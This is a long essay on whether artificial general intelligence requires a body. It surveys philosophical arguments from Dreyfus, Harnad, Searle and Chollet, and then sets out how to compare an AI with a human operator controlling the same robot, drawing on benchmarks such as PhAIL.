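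Citing LeCun in support of the argument from range is awkward, because he thinks the field should give up the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that humans are not general at all, and feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible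 problems.

The argument from range holds despite this dispute because it refers to the human range, which includes plumbing, however narrow that range may be. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves complain that Hassabis's definition of AGI, a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can do, seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion.

But they do not want a single system to do everything. They argue that an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, because a specialist will do each job better. They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. If LeCun had this measure in mind in July, he was complaining mainly that robots learn too slowly, and only secondarily that they cannot do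 chores.

### Hawking, a brain in a vat and an alien on the radio

In early 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They informally defined it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They dismissed the demand for a body as an "anthropocentric bias" that critics seem to apply only to AI. A reader quotes the passage in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

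Chen and his co-authors conclude from several cases that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and this did not make him any less intelligent. People would also call a brain in a vat intelligent, or a disembodied alien that communicated by radio. They would think an entity profoundly intelligent if it answered every question correctly and never moved. Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, adds that an octopus can control its eight arms independently and humans cannot, but nobody thinks humans lack general intelligence for that reason.

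These cases refute the view that only something with a working body can be intelligent. Will Conner, a Daily Nous reader and self-described novice, doubted that any serious expert believes intelligence requires a human body, and pointed out that many experts call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands it, those who ask for embodiment want a system that receives feedback from its environment and adapts to it. He was not quite right, since Hotz did want a body of roughly human size, though for the sake of the jobs it could do. Whether feedback requires a body is a separate dispute, in which *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that it does not.

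Conner also pointed out that the examples persuade readers that the alien and the brain are intelligent, but the conclusion is about *general* intelligence, which may require more. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, criticizes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Someone could therefore accept the Hawking and alien examples and still deny that a language model is AGI.

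Daniel Story, another reader, found a tension in the comment. Its definition uses human tasks as the standard, so its authors can hardly call a critic biased for including the human ability to control movement. He thought that, under their definition, the alien might be intelligent without having AGI. Chen and his co-authors could answer that motor control is not a cognitive task, or that the word "almost" leaves room for an exception, but either answer would need further argument. Their cases show that a thinker can do without movement, though controlling movement could still be one of the things a general system should be able to do.

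In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin repeated an old objection to judging intelligence by typed answers: a sufficiently large look-up table could in principle produce all the right replies without being intelligent. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*, a post from Brown University's robotics laboratory, also denies that language without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence, and compares language models to sophisticated calculators for words. But Maudlin's objection applies to robots too, since an equally large table of stored movements could in principle control one. Good performance on physical tasks would therefore be no more conclusive than good typed answers.

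### Missing limbs and missing skill

Hawking walked and wrote by hand as a young man, until motor neurone disease cut his muscles off from his brain. His case tells us little about an AI that drops plates while controlling a working robot, because he lost the means of carrying out a movement, whereas the AI lacks the skill.

Today's robots more often seem limited by their controllers than by their bodies. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of the robotics company Physical Intelligence said that even with simple robots "we are not yet at the level of a human operator". More than a decade earlier, according to Sequoia Capital's interview with the company, robots could already clean an entire house if a person teleoperated them. Physical Intelligence builds controllers, so it has an interest in identifying them as the main limitation, but the success of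 teleoperation supports its diagnosis.

A harder comparison is with someone paralysed from birth, who has never learned to control their limbs and might learn slowly or badly if surgeons restored the connection between brain and limbs in adulthood. Nobody would say that this person lacks general intelligence, so it may seem unfair to say that an AI lacks it because of the same inability. Chen and his co-authors insist that people should not demand more of machines than of one another.

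But definitions of AGI already demand more of machines than we require of a person to call them generally intelligent, even when those definitions have no physical requirement. People who are blind or cannot read have general intelligence, yet an AI without vision or literacy could not get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. We don't use a list of abilities to decide whether a person has general intelligence. AGI, however, names a stage of technology, and its standard comes from what people collectively or typically can do. A physical requirement therefore implies nothing about disabled people, just as a reading requirement implies nothing about people who cannot read. An individual's disability also cannot show that AGI should leave an ability out.

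### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Many people feel that physical skill has little to do with intelligence. Pothos and Widdows (2025) observe in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that we do not call someone intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle. Nor do we call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home. Evolution has given such abilities to most members of a species, so they don't distinguish one member from another. Pothos and Widdows still think the body matters, because symphonies and scientific theories depend on language together with invention, complex inference, self-awareness and embodiment.

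Their observation is about what people are praised for. Nobody calls an adult intelligent for speaking their native language either, yet everyone expects AGI to handle language. Psychologists designed intelligence tests to measure differences between people, and testing an ability that nearly everyone shares reveals few differences, but that ability may still be very hard to reproduce in a machine. Some philosophers go further and argue that all skilled action is intelligent, carpentry as much as chess.

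A better reason to distrust motor skill as a sign of intelligence comes from François Chollet, a Google researcher when he devised the puzzles that became the ARC-AGI tests. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. Efficiency depends on what the system already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the new situations were from the old. Developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

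Suppose two robots each fold nine towels out of ten correctly, one after 10,000 demonstrations and the other after ten. The second reached the same skill with a thousandth of the experience. But if its programmers had given it a towel-folding routine, its quick success would be evidence of their intelligence, not the robot's. Chollet makes the same point about chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, but a program can play well without being good at anything else. He concludes that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range.

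This is a problem for the argument from range. Engineers might train a robot at enormous expense for cooking, then nursing, then repairs, until it covered everything on the list. It would have the range of a human but perhaps very little ability to do anything outside the list. Chollet classes a robot that passes the coffee test as showing "broad generalization", the ability to deal with unforeseen situations within one area, such as housework. His standard for generality is higher, because the system must handle entirely new tasks anywhere within human experience.

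But Chollet's definition does not exclude physical skills. Human experience includes tying knots and carrying trays, and working out a new grip in a few attempts is as good an example of acquiring a skill as solving a new puzzle. In Chollet's puzzles, a solver sees a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares changes into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models score close to the maximum on the original set, but questions whether they can reuse the rules they infer. Even if they can, the puzzles do not measure how quickly a model would learn to use a robot hand.

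Chen and his co-authors do not accept that efficiency matters. In a passage that a reader quotes at Daily Nous, they respond to the complaint that language models need far more data than children. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a year. Chollet could agree about the chess and still call the faster learner more intelligent. Anyone who wants a physical requirement has to decide whether efficiency matters, because that determines whether the AI must already have manual skills or must be able to learn them.

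### The conditional version of the requirement

A more modest requirement is possible. An AI need not own a body, but if someone gave it a suitable one, it should learn to control it about as well and as fast as a person would. A robot is suitable for a task if a practised person can do the task by teleoperating it. In symbols, for a suitable body B, a physical task T and a practice time t, the requirement is that

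S_AI(B, T, t) ≳ S_human(B, T, t)

where S is the level of skill after that much practice and ≳ means "at least roughly equal to". Both the person and the AI start without experience of the particular robot.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came close to this idea in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. People need very little training to do useful work by teleoperating existing robots, so he considers robotics a problem of algorithms, not hardware or data. He argued that an AI that learned as people do would largely solve it, and that without one, companies have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes. Hotz had similarly imagined code that could run on any robot and learn to control it without breaking it.

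Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, applies the same thinking to all work. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that by the usual idea of AGI "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He would rather build something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who can learn any job than a system that can already do every job.

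The conditional version avoids the objection from Hawking, the vat and the radio alien because it doesn't count the lack of a body as a failure. It depends instead on what the brain or the alien would do with a robot. Nobody knows this about the alien, so its physical ability should be judged unknown. An AI doesn't have to match the octopus either, because a body that no person could operate is not suitable. If engineers have trained a robot for months in one kitchen, it gets credit only for how quickly it learns something new, not for its skill in that kitchen. An AI that talks a cook through a recipe over an earpiece does not pass, because it relies on the cook's ability to control their own hands.

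Someone who reserves AGI for cognitive ability can accept that the condition is fair and still deny that it belongs in the definition, but that position is now harder to defend. Morris and colleagues excluded physical tasks but counted learning new tasks among the abilities AGI should have, so they would have to explain why learning to work a robot is an exception. The exception is even harder to defend for those who define AGI as AI that can do anything a person can do at a computer, because a person can teleoperate a robot from a computer, using a controller and a camera picture on the screen. If Brockman's standard covers everything people do at a computer, it includes some physical work.

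Like Moravec, Sutskever thinks evolution may have given people an enormous head start in seeing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but has been good at recognising cars since early childhood. Sutskever said that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, but that teaching one to pick up a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does seemed "very out of reach". If he is right about evolution, the speed at which people learn manual work exaggerates their intelligence as Chollet defines it, because his definition takes inherited knowledge into account. By that definition, an AI could learn such work more slowly than a person and be no less intelligent. Its developers could compensate by training it beforehand on simulations and videos, but nobody knows how much training would be equivalent to what people inherit. The conditional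 requirement is therefore easier to defend as a standard for matching people than as a measure of pure learning ability.

Speed may also matter less for a machine because, as Patel notes, AI systems can share what they learn across copies. An AI that needs 1,000 hours to master a job on a robot, when a person needs ten, fails the condition by a factor of a hundred. But its owner could then copy the result to a million identical robots, while a million people would need ten million hours of practice in total. An employer would care about the total, while a researcher who wanted to know whether the AI could quickly learn to use an unfamiliar robot would care about the 1,000 hours. Someone who wants AGI to mean "able to take over human work" could therefore drop the words "as fast" and keep the rest of the condition.

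Finally, the condition concerns what an AI *would* do with a robot body, which its developers cannot infer from its results in mathematics or programming. A language model that has never been connected to a robot has neither passed nor failed. Even after a trial, the result may be unclear, for instance if the model wrote and trained a separate policy for the robot instead of controlling it directly. It would be reasonable to credit the model if it did this unaided within the practice time, because it would have used its own experience to gain control of the body. If engineers designed the training, much of the credit would be theirs.

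## Does intelligence depend on having a body?

Some philosophers and researchers hold that thinking itself depends on having a body. In their view, a bodiless system cannot be generally intelligent even at tasks people do by thought alone, such as proving a theorem or planning a journey. If they are right, such a system will fail even definitions of AGI that leave out physical work.

People who say that intelligence depends on having a body mean different things. Some make a constitutive claim, that a body is part of what intelligence is. Others make an acquisition claim, that a system needs a body to become intelligent, though it might remain intelligent after losing the body. Still others make a testing claim, that only bodily performance can show whether a system is intelligent. Stephen Hawking remained intelligent after losing almost all movement, which seems to count against a crude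 constitutive claim, although a defender can reply that he still had a living body with working senses. His case is consistent with the acquisition claim, because he had learned about the world while he could still move. The testing claim is about evidence, so it could be true even if minds can exist without bodies.

### Recognition as a bodily skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" in the *Review of Metaphysics* in September 1967. Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), returned to the subject with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

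1. People do not recognise things by checking a list of features. They take in the whole first, and the whole determines how the details look. The same haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh.
2. Recognition therefore depends on an expectation that is partly indefinite. Someone who sips milk while expecting water tastes neither at first, and has to find the right expectation before noticing whether the milk is sour.
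3. Such expectations are bodily skills. To learn the feel of silk, a person has to learn to move a hand in a certain way. The skill also carries over between senses and limbs, so people can recognise a rough surface with their hands, their feet or even their eyes.
4. A digital computer works only on definite data under explicit rules, so it cannot have expectations of this kind.
5. All intelligent behaviour depends on recognising patterns, so a digital computer cannot be intelligent.

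Dreyfus expected a computer to fail for the same reason even if it had wheels and mechanical arms. He allowed only that an artificial agent might succeed if its parts were sufficiently like a human being's. Despite the title of his 1967 paper, he was arguing mainly against digital computers. He based his account on human experience, so it is unclear what an artificial body would need in order to count.

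Dreyfus's best example was speech. The machines of the time could tell apart somewhere between 20 and 100 sound patterns, and beyond that the patterns were too close together for the programs to separate. People hear the same sound differently depending on the meaning they expect, and Dreyfus thought further progress was unlikely. Digital computers without bodies now turn almost anyone's speech into text. He was right that lists of features would not be enough, but the fourth step of his argument has failed. Neural networks running on ordinary digital hardware learn from examples and use the surrounding words to interpret an unclear sound.

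Dreyfus also disagreed with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, about which abilities machines would acquire first. Simon expected engineers to automate thinking long before they could build comparably flexible senses, hands and legs. Dreyfus asked what would happen if the "higher" forms of intelligence were derived from and guided by the "lower" ones. Machines have acquired these abilities in the order Simon expected, but more slowly than he predicted. He had said that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

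Papert (1968), in an early reply titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked the suggestion that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. The sociologist Harry Collins raised a deeper objection in a debate with Dreyfus, which Guo discusses in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*. Collins thought that the core of human cognition was social practice, not the biological body. If so, a language model that has learned from an enormous written record of social life may have more of that core than a robot that has spent its time alone in a laboratory. But reading about a practice is different from taking part in it, so Collins's view does not clearly favour language models.

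### Starting with creatures that move

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave the acquisition claim its most practical form in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). Like Moravec, he argued from how long sensing and moving took to evolve, and he inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once those abilities are in place. In his view, AI researchers had skipped the hard part because they did the perceiving themselves and gave their programs ready-made symbols to describe the world.

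Brooks wanted to begin with simple robots that could cope with real rooms, and to build their control systems in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. Each layer responded directly to the sensors, without a central program first building a complete description of the room. Critics thought he rejected internal models altogether. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later passage in which he called that criticism invalid and said that a robot could have partial models of the world.

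Brooks's argument concerns how to build an intelligent machine, so the results of other methods are relevant to it. An early reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, objected that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are cheaper and easier to run. The reply looks stronger now that Astra works in environments of this kind. Brooks was probably right that perception was the harder problem, but it did not follow that researchers had to solve it first.

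### How words get their meaning

A program that has handled only words may have no idea what they are about, because it lacks grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it refers to in the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown symbols. A codebreaker might manage it using a first language and some experience of life, but Harnad thought nobody could learn a *first* language this way.

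His solution starts with the senses. Seeing a horse produces an internal copy of the shape it casts on the eye, and by comparing such copies a person can tell one horse from another. To call something a horse, a person also needs to have learned which features separate horses from mules, giraffes and everything else. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples with their names attached. Once "horse" and "stripes" have a grounding of this kind, other words can borrow it:

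zebra = horse + stripes

Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from this description.

The proposal requires less of a body than people often suppose. A camera on a wall and a teacher who corrects mistakes would do much to ground the word "horse", and the zebra example shows that descriptions can supply much of the remaining vocabulary. Harnad would probably want more. Subhomoy Bakshi reports in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) that in 2024 Harnad still denied that language models understand language in the way general intelligence needs. Harnad argued that training them on pictures as well as text only replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image one, because the model receives the images as statistical codes. But a robot's computer also receives camera images as codes, so if encoding were the problem, robots would have it too. The argument therefore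 needs an account of what movement adds.

### The Chinese Room inside a robot

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, raised a related doubt by imagining himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand back for those he receives, going only by their shapes. People outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. Searle says that he still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program would understand no more than he does. One objection is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand a word.

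Another objection was that the computer needed a body. It might understand if it were inside a robot with a television camera and made the robot walk and handle things. Searle's answer, quoted in Lee (2002), *The Robot Reply*, was to put the room, with himself in it, inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know this and is still only following rules, so he understands no more than before. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he added that his opponents had tacitly conceded his point, since anyone who asks for a body admits that manipulating symbols is not enough.

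The Chinese Room argument does not support calls for embodied AI, although critics of language models often cite it alongside them. If Searle is right, a program does not gain understanding by controlling a robot. He thought that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain, which depend on what the machine consists of rather than on whether it has a body.

*Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) tries to defend the idea that a robot could understand against Searle's argument. That argument works only if Searle can do everything the machine does and still report that he understands nothing. If the machine has to see, he must also do the work of its camera. Either he looks at the scene and so sees it, or he waits for the camera's symbols and is doing only part of the machine's work. This answer has some force, but it depends on counting the camera as part of the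 mind rather than as a device that supplies it with data. The dispute also matters little to most definitions of AGI, because they set standards for what a system can do, and a system in Searle's room could meet them without understanding anything.

### The argument from animals

The best-known recent case that intelligence depends on having a body came from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers in August 2025. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. They observe that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees forms an evolutionary continuum with our own. They call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may play a crucial role.

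As an existence proof, animals show that intelligence can occur in a body, but not that it requires one. Every known general intelligence also consists of cells and needs food, yet few people would list those as requirements. Bakshi counts human intelligence as the only known case of general intelligence, a "sample of one", and warns against mistaking its features for a definition.

The way the sample came about is a further problem. Let N be the hypothesis that general intelligence needs a body, and let E be the observation that every natural general intelligence has one. The weight of E as evidence for N depends on the ratio

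P(E | N) / P(E | not N).

If intelligence requires a body, the probability that every example has one is 1. If it doesn't, the probability is still about 1, because evolution works on organisms and so would have produced only examples with bodies. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore about 1, and the observation hardly favours either side. Only engineers could have produced a counterexample, and until recently they had no candidates.

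The argument also depends partly on definitions. Fellous and colleagues suggest describing intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Anything that fits this description has a body, so the description assumes much of what the argument is supposed to prove. They also suggest that a body may turn simulated general intelligence, which language models may already show, into actual general intelligence. That distinction is clear for some activities, since a simulated aeroplane carries no passengers, as Harnad pointed out. It is less clear for mathematics, because a program that simulates a mathematician and arrives at a valid proof has produced a real proof.

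The workshop's argument about causes is stronger than its argument about animals. An agent that explores for itself changes its surroundings, learns what its actions do and meets rewards and punishments that mean something to it. It can then adapt when conditions change. Benjamin Spiegel relies on a similar idea in *AGI is Not Multimodal* (2025). He argues that combining large networks for text, images and other kinds of data is sure to fail in the near term, and that researchers should treat interaction with the environment as primary. He expects such systems to lack abilities such as sensorimotor reasoning and planning movements, so part of his case repeats the argument from range. He also expects them to lack social coordination, which is a fairer test of a bodiless mind.

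If intelligence depends on feedback from an environment, that feedback may not have to come through a physical body. Fellous and colleagues partly accept this, because their definition of an embodied system includes simulated ones. A simulated animal in a simulated forest counts, provided it has sensors, actuators, physical constraints and a lasting identity. Their hypothesis is therefore weaker than it sounds and does not imply that AGI needs a robot.

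### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, which is narrower than the workshop's definition. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent, causal values that depend on things outside the symbols. Under their definition, an agent is anything that continuously senses an environment and acts in it, so a program can be one. They call an agent intelligent if it has four properties, and argue that it can acquire each of them without a body.

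To have motivation, an agent must prefer some states of its environment to others. This ranking must come from outside the symbols, but a person's feedback can supply it. Prediction does not need grounding, since language models can predict how a text continues without it. To understand causes, an agent must act and observe the results in an environment with stable rules, which software can provide. To learn from experience, it must be able to judge which states are better and find ways to reach them. Programs have learned chess and Go this way, by trial and error, without a physical board.

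Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that roams the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Someone asks it to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes, build small paid programs, compare the returns and expand whatever works best. A human helper transfers money and gets past websites that block bots, but follows only direct instructions, so the model has to come up with every idea.

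The agent is a thought experiment, and showing that software can have each of the four properties does not show that one system can have all of them to a high degree in the same digital environment. The claim that intelligence requires grounding is also less secure than the claim that it does not require a body, because the four properties could be enough for intelligence without being necessary for it. Ma and Narayanan try to address this second problem by checking five established definitions of intelligence, and they say that prediction alone could not satisfy any of them.

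They concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, such as a feel for how a stack of plates will fall, although in theory it can come from pictures and sound. They answer that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition, because an agent only has to master its own environment. That may be true of intelligence in the broad sense, but a *general* intelligence that couldn't predict how plates will fall would have a noticeable gap in its abilities. They also expected AI to arise first from embodiment, because rich and consistent digital worlds are so hard to make, but by late 2026 the order looked more like the reverse.

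Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, argued in July 2026 that a body provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. He finds the evidence for embodied thinking substantial. People seem to build abstract ideas from bodily ones, as when they "grasp" an argument or think of "more" as higher up. Some patients with brain damage can still reason logically but have lost access to signals from their bodies, and they make systematically bad decisions. But he thinks the evidence doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible without a body, so he gives up that stronger claim.

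His rejection of the strong claim is sound, but it seems inconsistent with his method. He lists embodiment among 23 constraints and says he includes a constraint only if any general intelligence would need it. His evidence also doesn't fully support the moderate claim. The patients show that human decisions use bodily signals, and the metaphors show how people may acquire their concepts. Neither rules out that a system with a different history could reach the same concepts another way.

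### A Turing test for robots

In 1991 Harnad also proposed the Total Turing Test, because Turing's typed conversation leaves out most of what people do, such as recognising and handling objects. To pass, a robot must do everything real people can do, among real objects and people, in a way that nobody can distinguish from how people do it. The robot need not look human. Harnad compared a test of only some abilities to laws of motion that apply only to some movements of some objects. Many wrong theories could account for those movements, but few would also account for the rest.

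He also doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test without a robot's abilities, whether or not anyone tested them. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the world "till doomsday" from hearsay alone. He again cited animals as evidence, since many species can move and none has language without movement. *Peeking Behind the Screen* takes this idea to an extreme, arguing that only something with a human life and essentially a human body could pass a rigorous typed test, so the test is as useless as certifying people's strength with a rock that nobody can lift.

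Language models have made both views harder to defend. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen as evidence that language models can pass the Turing test. Harnad's version of the test has no time limit, and a sufficiently cunning interrogator might still find questions that expose a system without a body. But systems can learn much more from words alone than he imagined.

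One problem with the Total Turing Test is that Hawking would have failed it. Harnad anticipated this kind of objection and replied that science should explain the normal case before the exceptions. This is a reasonable research plan, but it means accepting that someone with a mind can fail the test. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, noticed a deeper conflict. Harnad held that no behaviour makes it even probable that something else has a mind, because the only evidence is private experience. If so, adding walking and grasping cannot make the test a more trustworthy way to detect minds. The larger test is still better for the more modest purpose of measuring the range of a system's abilities.

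### Theorems and unfamiliar games

Astra had no body when it helped to prove new theorems about prime numbers. Mathematics is the clearest example of work done by thought alone. If abstract reasoning had to grow out of a thinker's own bodily skills, as Dreyfus suspected, Astra should not have been able to do this work.

Those who think intelligence requires a body can reply that the model learned from text written by mathematicians who had bodies. It may have inherited its grounding from them, much as the word "zebra" in Harnad's example inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". This is quite plausible, but it means that the system needs only a record left by others who had bodies, not a body of its own.

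This reply applies less well to ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the ARC-AGI tests. The test consists of interactive games without instructions, so a player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Because the games are new, a written record of other people's experience is of limited help. The ARC Prize Foundation nevertheless recorded a near-perfect score for Astra. The model had to learn about causes by intervening, which is the benefit Fellous and colleagues expect from embodiment, but it did so through a screen.

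The games are much simpler than a kitchen, with few possible actions and nothing that slips, spills or breaks. Scores also depend partly on the software that connects a model to the games, and success at one set of puzzles does not establish general intelligence. If controlling a piece in a game counts as having a body of sorts, then any computer can supply one, and the claim that intelligence needs a body no longer counts against software.

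These results weaken the acquisition claim most. Systems without bodies have learned advanced mathematics and how to work out a new environment, and the claim implies that they could learn neither. A narrower claim may still be true, that a body is the most efficient way to learn how physical things behave, and perhaps the only practical one. The results also weaken the constitutive claim if it is a prediction about what systems without bodies can do. A defender can still refuse to call Astra's proofs intelligent because Astra has no body, but then no achievement could count against the claim, and it becomes a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence".

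Better performance on a screen doesn't affect the testing claim. Someone who thinks that such performance is inadequate evidence of intelligence will still need to see what an AI does with a robot.

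## How to compare an AI with a human in the same robot body

A robot that takes four minutes to fold a towel may have a bad controller or bad hands, and nobody can tell which by watching it. The human-operator baseline, which is how well a practised person does the task by teleoperating the same robot, helps to find out. If the AI does worse than the person, the motors and fingers don't explain the gap, because the person used them too.

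For a fair comparison, the experimenter chooses the robot, the tasks and the person before anyone sees a result, then chooses the measures and runs enough trials to rule out luck. Someone also has to check that the AI was in control during the trials that count in its favour.

### The robot, the tasks and the person

"The same robot" has to include its cameras, its gripper and the layout of the workspace. PhAIL, a public leaderboard that the company Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026, shows how much the layout matters. One of four AI policies or a person controls a robot arm with a pincer, moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. When one bin blocked the external camera's view of the other, the share of items that Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 moved fell by 22 percentage points, according to PhAIL's launch post. If someone moved the camera between the human's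 test and the AI's, the difference in their scores might mostly reflect that change.

PhAIL's software picks at random which model runs next, and the attendant who loads the bins doesn't know which one it is. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) considers this blind rotation within one session the most useful rule in the protocol. The human operator should also see roughly what the policy sees. Someone standing beside the arm can judge depth directly, which is an advantage over a policy that has only camera images.

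Developers should not choose the tasks after finding out what their robot does well. The choice of person to compare it with matters just as much. In *RL-100* (2025), a learned policy pushed a T-shaped block into position 20 times in a fixed period, while an expert operator managed 17 and a novice 13. The policy was 18% more productive than the expert and 54% more productive than the novice, so a report should say how skilled the human was.

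### Operators and bare hands

A person using their own body provides a different comparison, which tests the robot's body and its controller together. PhAIL's launch post gives both. People moved 1,331 items an hour by hand and 330 by teleoperating the arm. The best AI policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, moved 64. The AI's shortfall against bare hands splits into two factors:

64/1,331 = (330/1,331) × (64/330), or 0.05 ≈ 0.25 × 0.19

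People worked at a quarter of their normal speed when they operated the robot. The AI reached only 19% of what people achieved with the same robot, and only this second comparison measures the controller.

Teleoperation adds its own handicaps to those of the robot's body. Operators usually cannot feel what the robot touches. Images and commands also take time to transmit, so operators react late. ReNeu Robotics Lab's *Dexterous Telemanipulation Framework* (2025) also lists inaccurate tracking of the operator's hand, artificial touch that can distract, and differences in shape between human and robot hands.

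*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) measured the combined effect of a robot body and its interface on human performance in ten household tasks, with 40 trials for each task and method. People folded a small towel by hand in 22 seconds and never failed. Operators using a virtual-reality interface and two robot arms took 234 seconds and succeeded in 31 trials, even though they had more than three months' experience. Success also depended on the interface. Operators folded 32 towels with a pair of hand-held model arms whose movements the robot copied, and 35 with a similar device that also passed the forces on the robot's arms back to them. The device with force feedback produced more successes than the one without it on all ten tasks.

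The operator baseline is therefore a minimum for what the robot's body can do, so an AI that falls short of it is limited by its control of the body. An AI that beats it may still be far from human-level control, because the operator had limited vision and no sense of touch.

For an employer, comparing the robot with a person working with bare hands is more useful than comparing it with a person controlling the same robot. ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026) reports that in a ten-hour parcel-sorting contest held by the robot maker Figure AI in May 2026, an intern handled 12,924 packages and the company's F.03 robots handled 12,732. The robots worked in shifts, while the intern took the breaks and lunch he was legally entitled to, according to ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest*. The robots nearly kept up, but we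 can't tell from the totals whether better hands or a better policy would have put them ahead, or how many packages lay the right way up.

### What to measure

The success rate is the share of trials that meet a rule written down beforehand, for example "the bottle is in the box at the end". The simplest comparison divides the AI's rate by the operator's:

R = p_AI / p_operator

A value of 1 means parity. R is easy to read, but it misleads in several situations. When both success rates are near 100%, it obscures large differences in failure rates. If the AI succeeds 99% of the time and the operator 99.9%, R is 0.99 even though the AI fails ten times as often, so the failure rates should be reported too. A weak operator also raises R. A hypothetical policy that folded 35 of the 40 towels would score 1.13 against the VR operators but exactly 1 against those with force feedback. R also does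 not account for how long the task takes.

Speed comparisons need care because many researchers average completion times over successful trials only. In *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026), a three-armed robot using the older of two policies took an average of 150 seconds to put a towel on a hanger, but that average covers only the 17 successes in 25 trials. If failed attempts took equally long, the robot would need 150/0.68, or about 221 seconds, for each towel it hung.

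Arkhangelskiy combines speed and reliability in one figure, human-relative throughput, which is the operator's average time per item divided by the AI's. An item that the robot loses for good counts as taking 240 seconds, the maximum the calculation allows. The averages were 10.5 seconds for operators and 77.7 for π0.5. The ratio was 13.8% when computed separately for each kind of object and then averaged. PhAIL thus gives three figures for how close π0.5 came to a human operator: 49% by items moved before time ran out, 19% by items per hour and 14% by human-relative throughput.

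The choice of measure changed which AI came first, so testers who choose it after seeing the results can often determine the winner. GR00T led on items placed within 30 seconds, and π0.5 led on throughput relative to the human's. A smaller policy called ACT had the best chance of beating the operator on a single item, because it was often quick when it did succeed.

Interventions per hour show how much human labour a robot still needs, but the figure depends on which events the testers count. PhAIL's launch post gives π0.5 an average of four minutes between failures or assists, which is 15 an hour. That count includes items the robot failed to move, whereas the attendant pressed the safety stop in only 4.2% of π0.5's runs.

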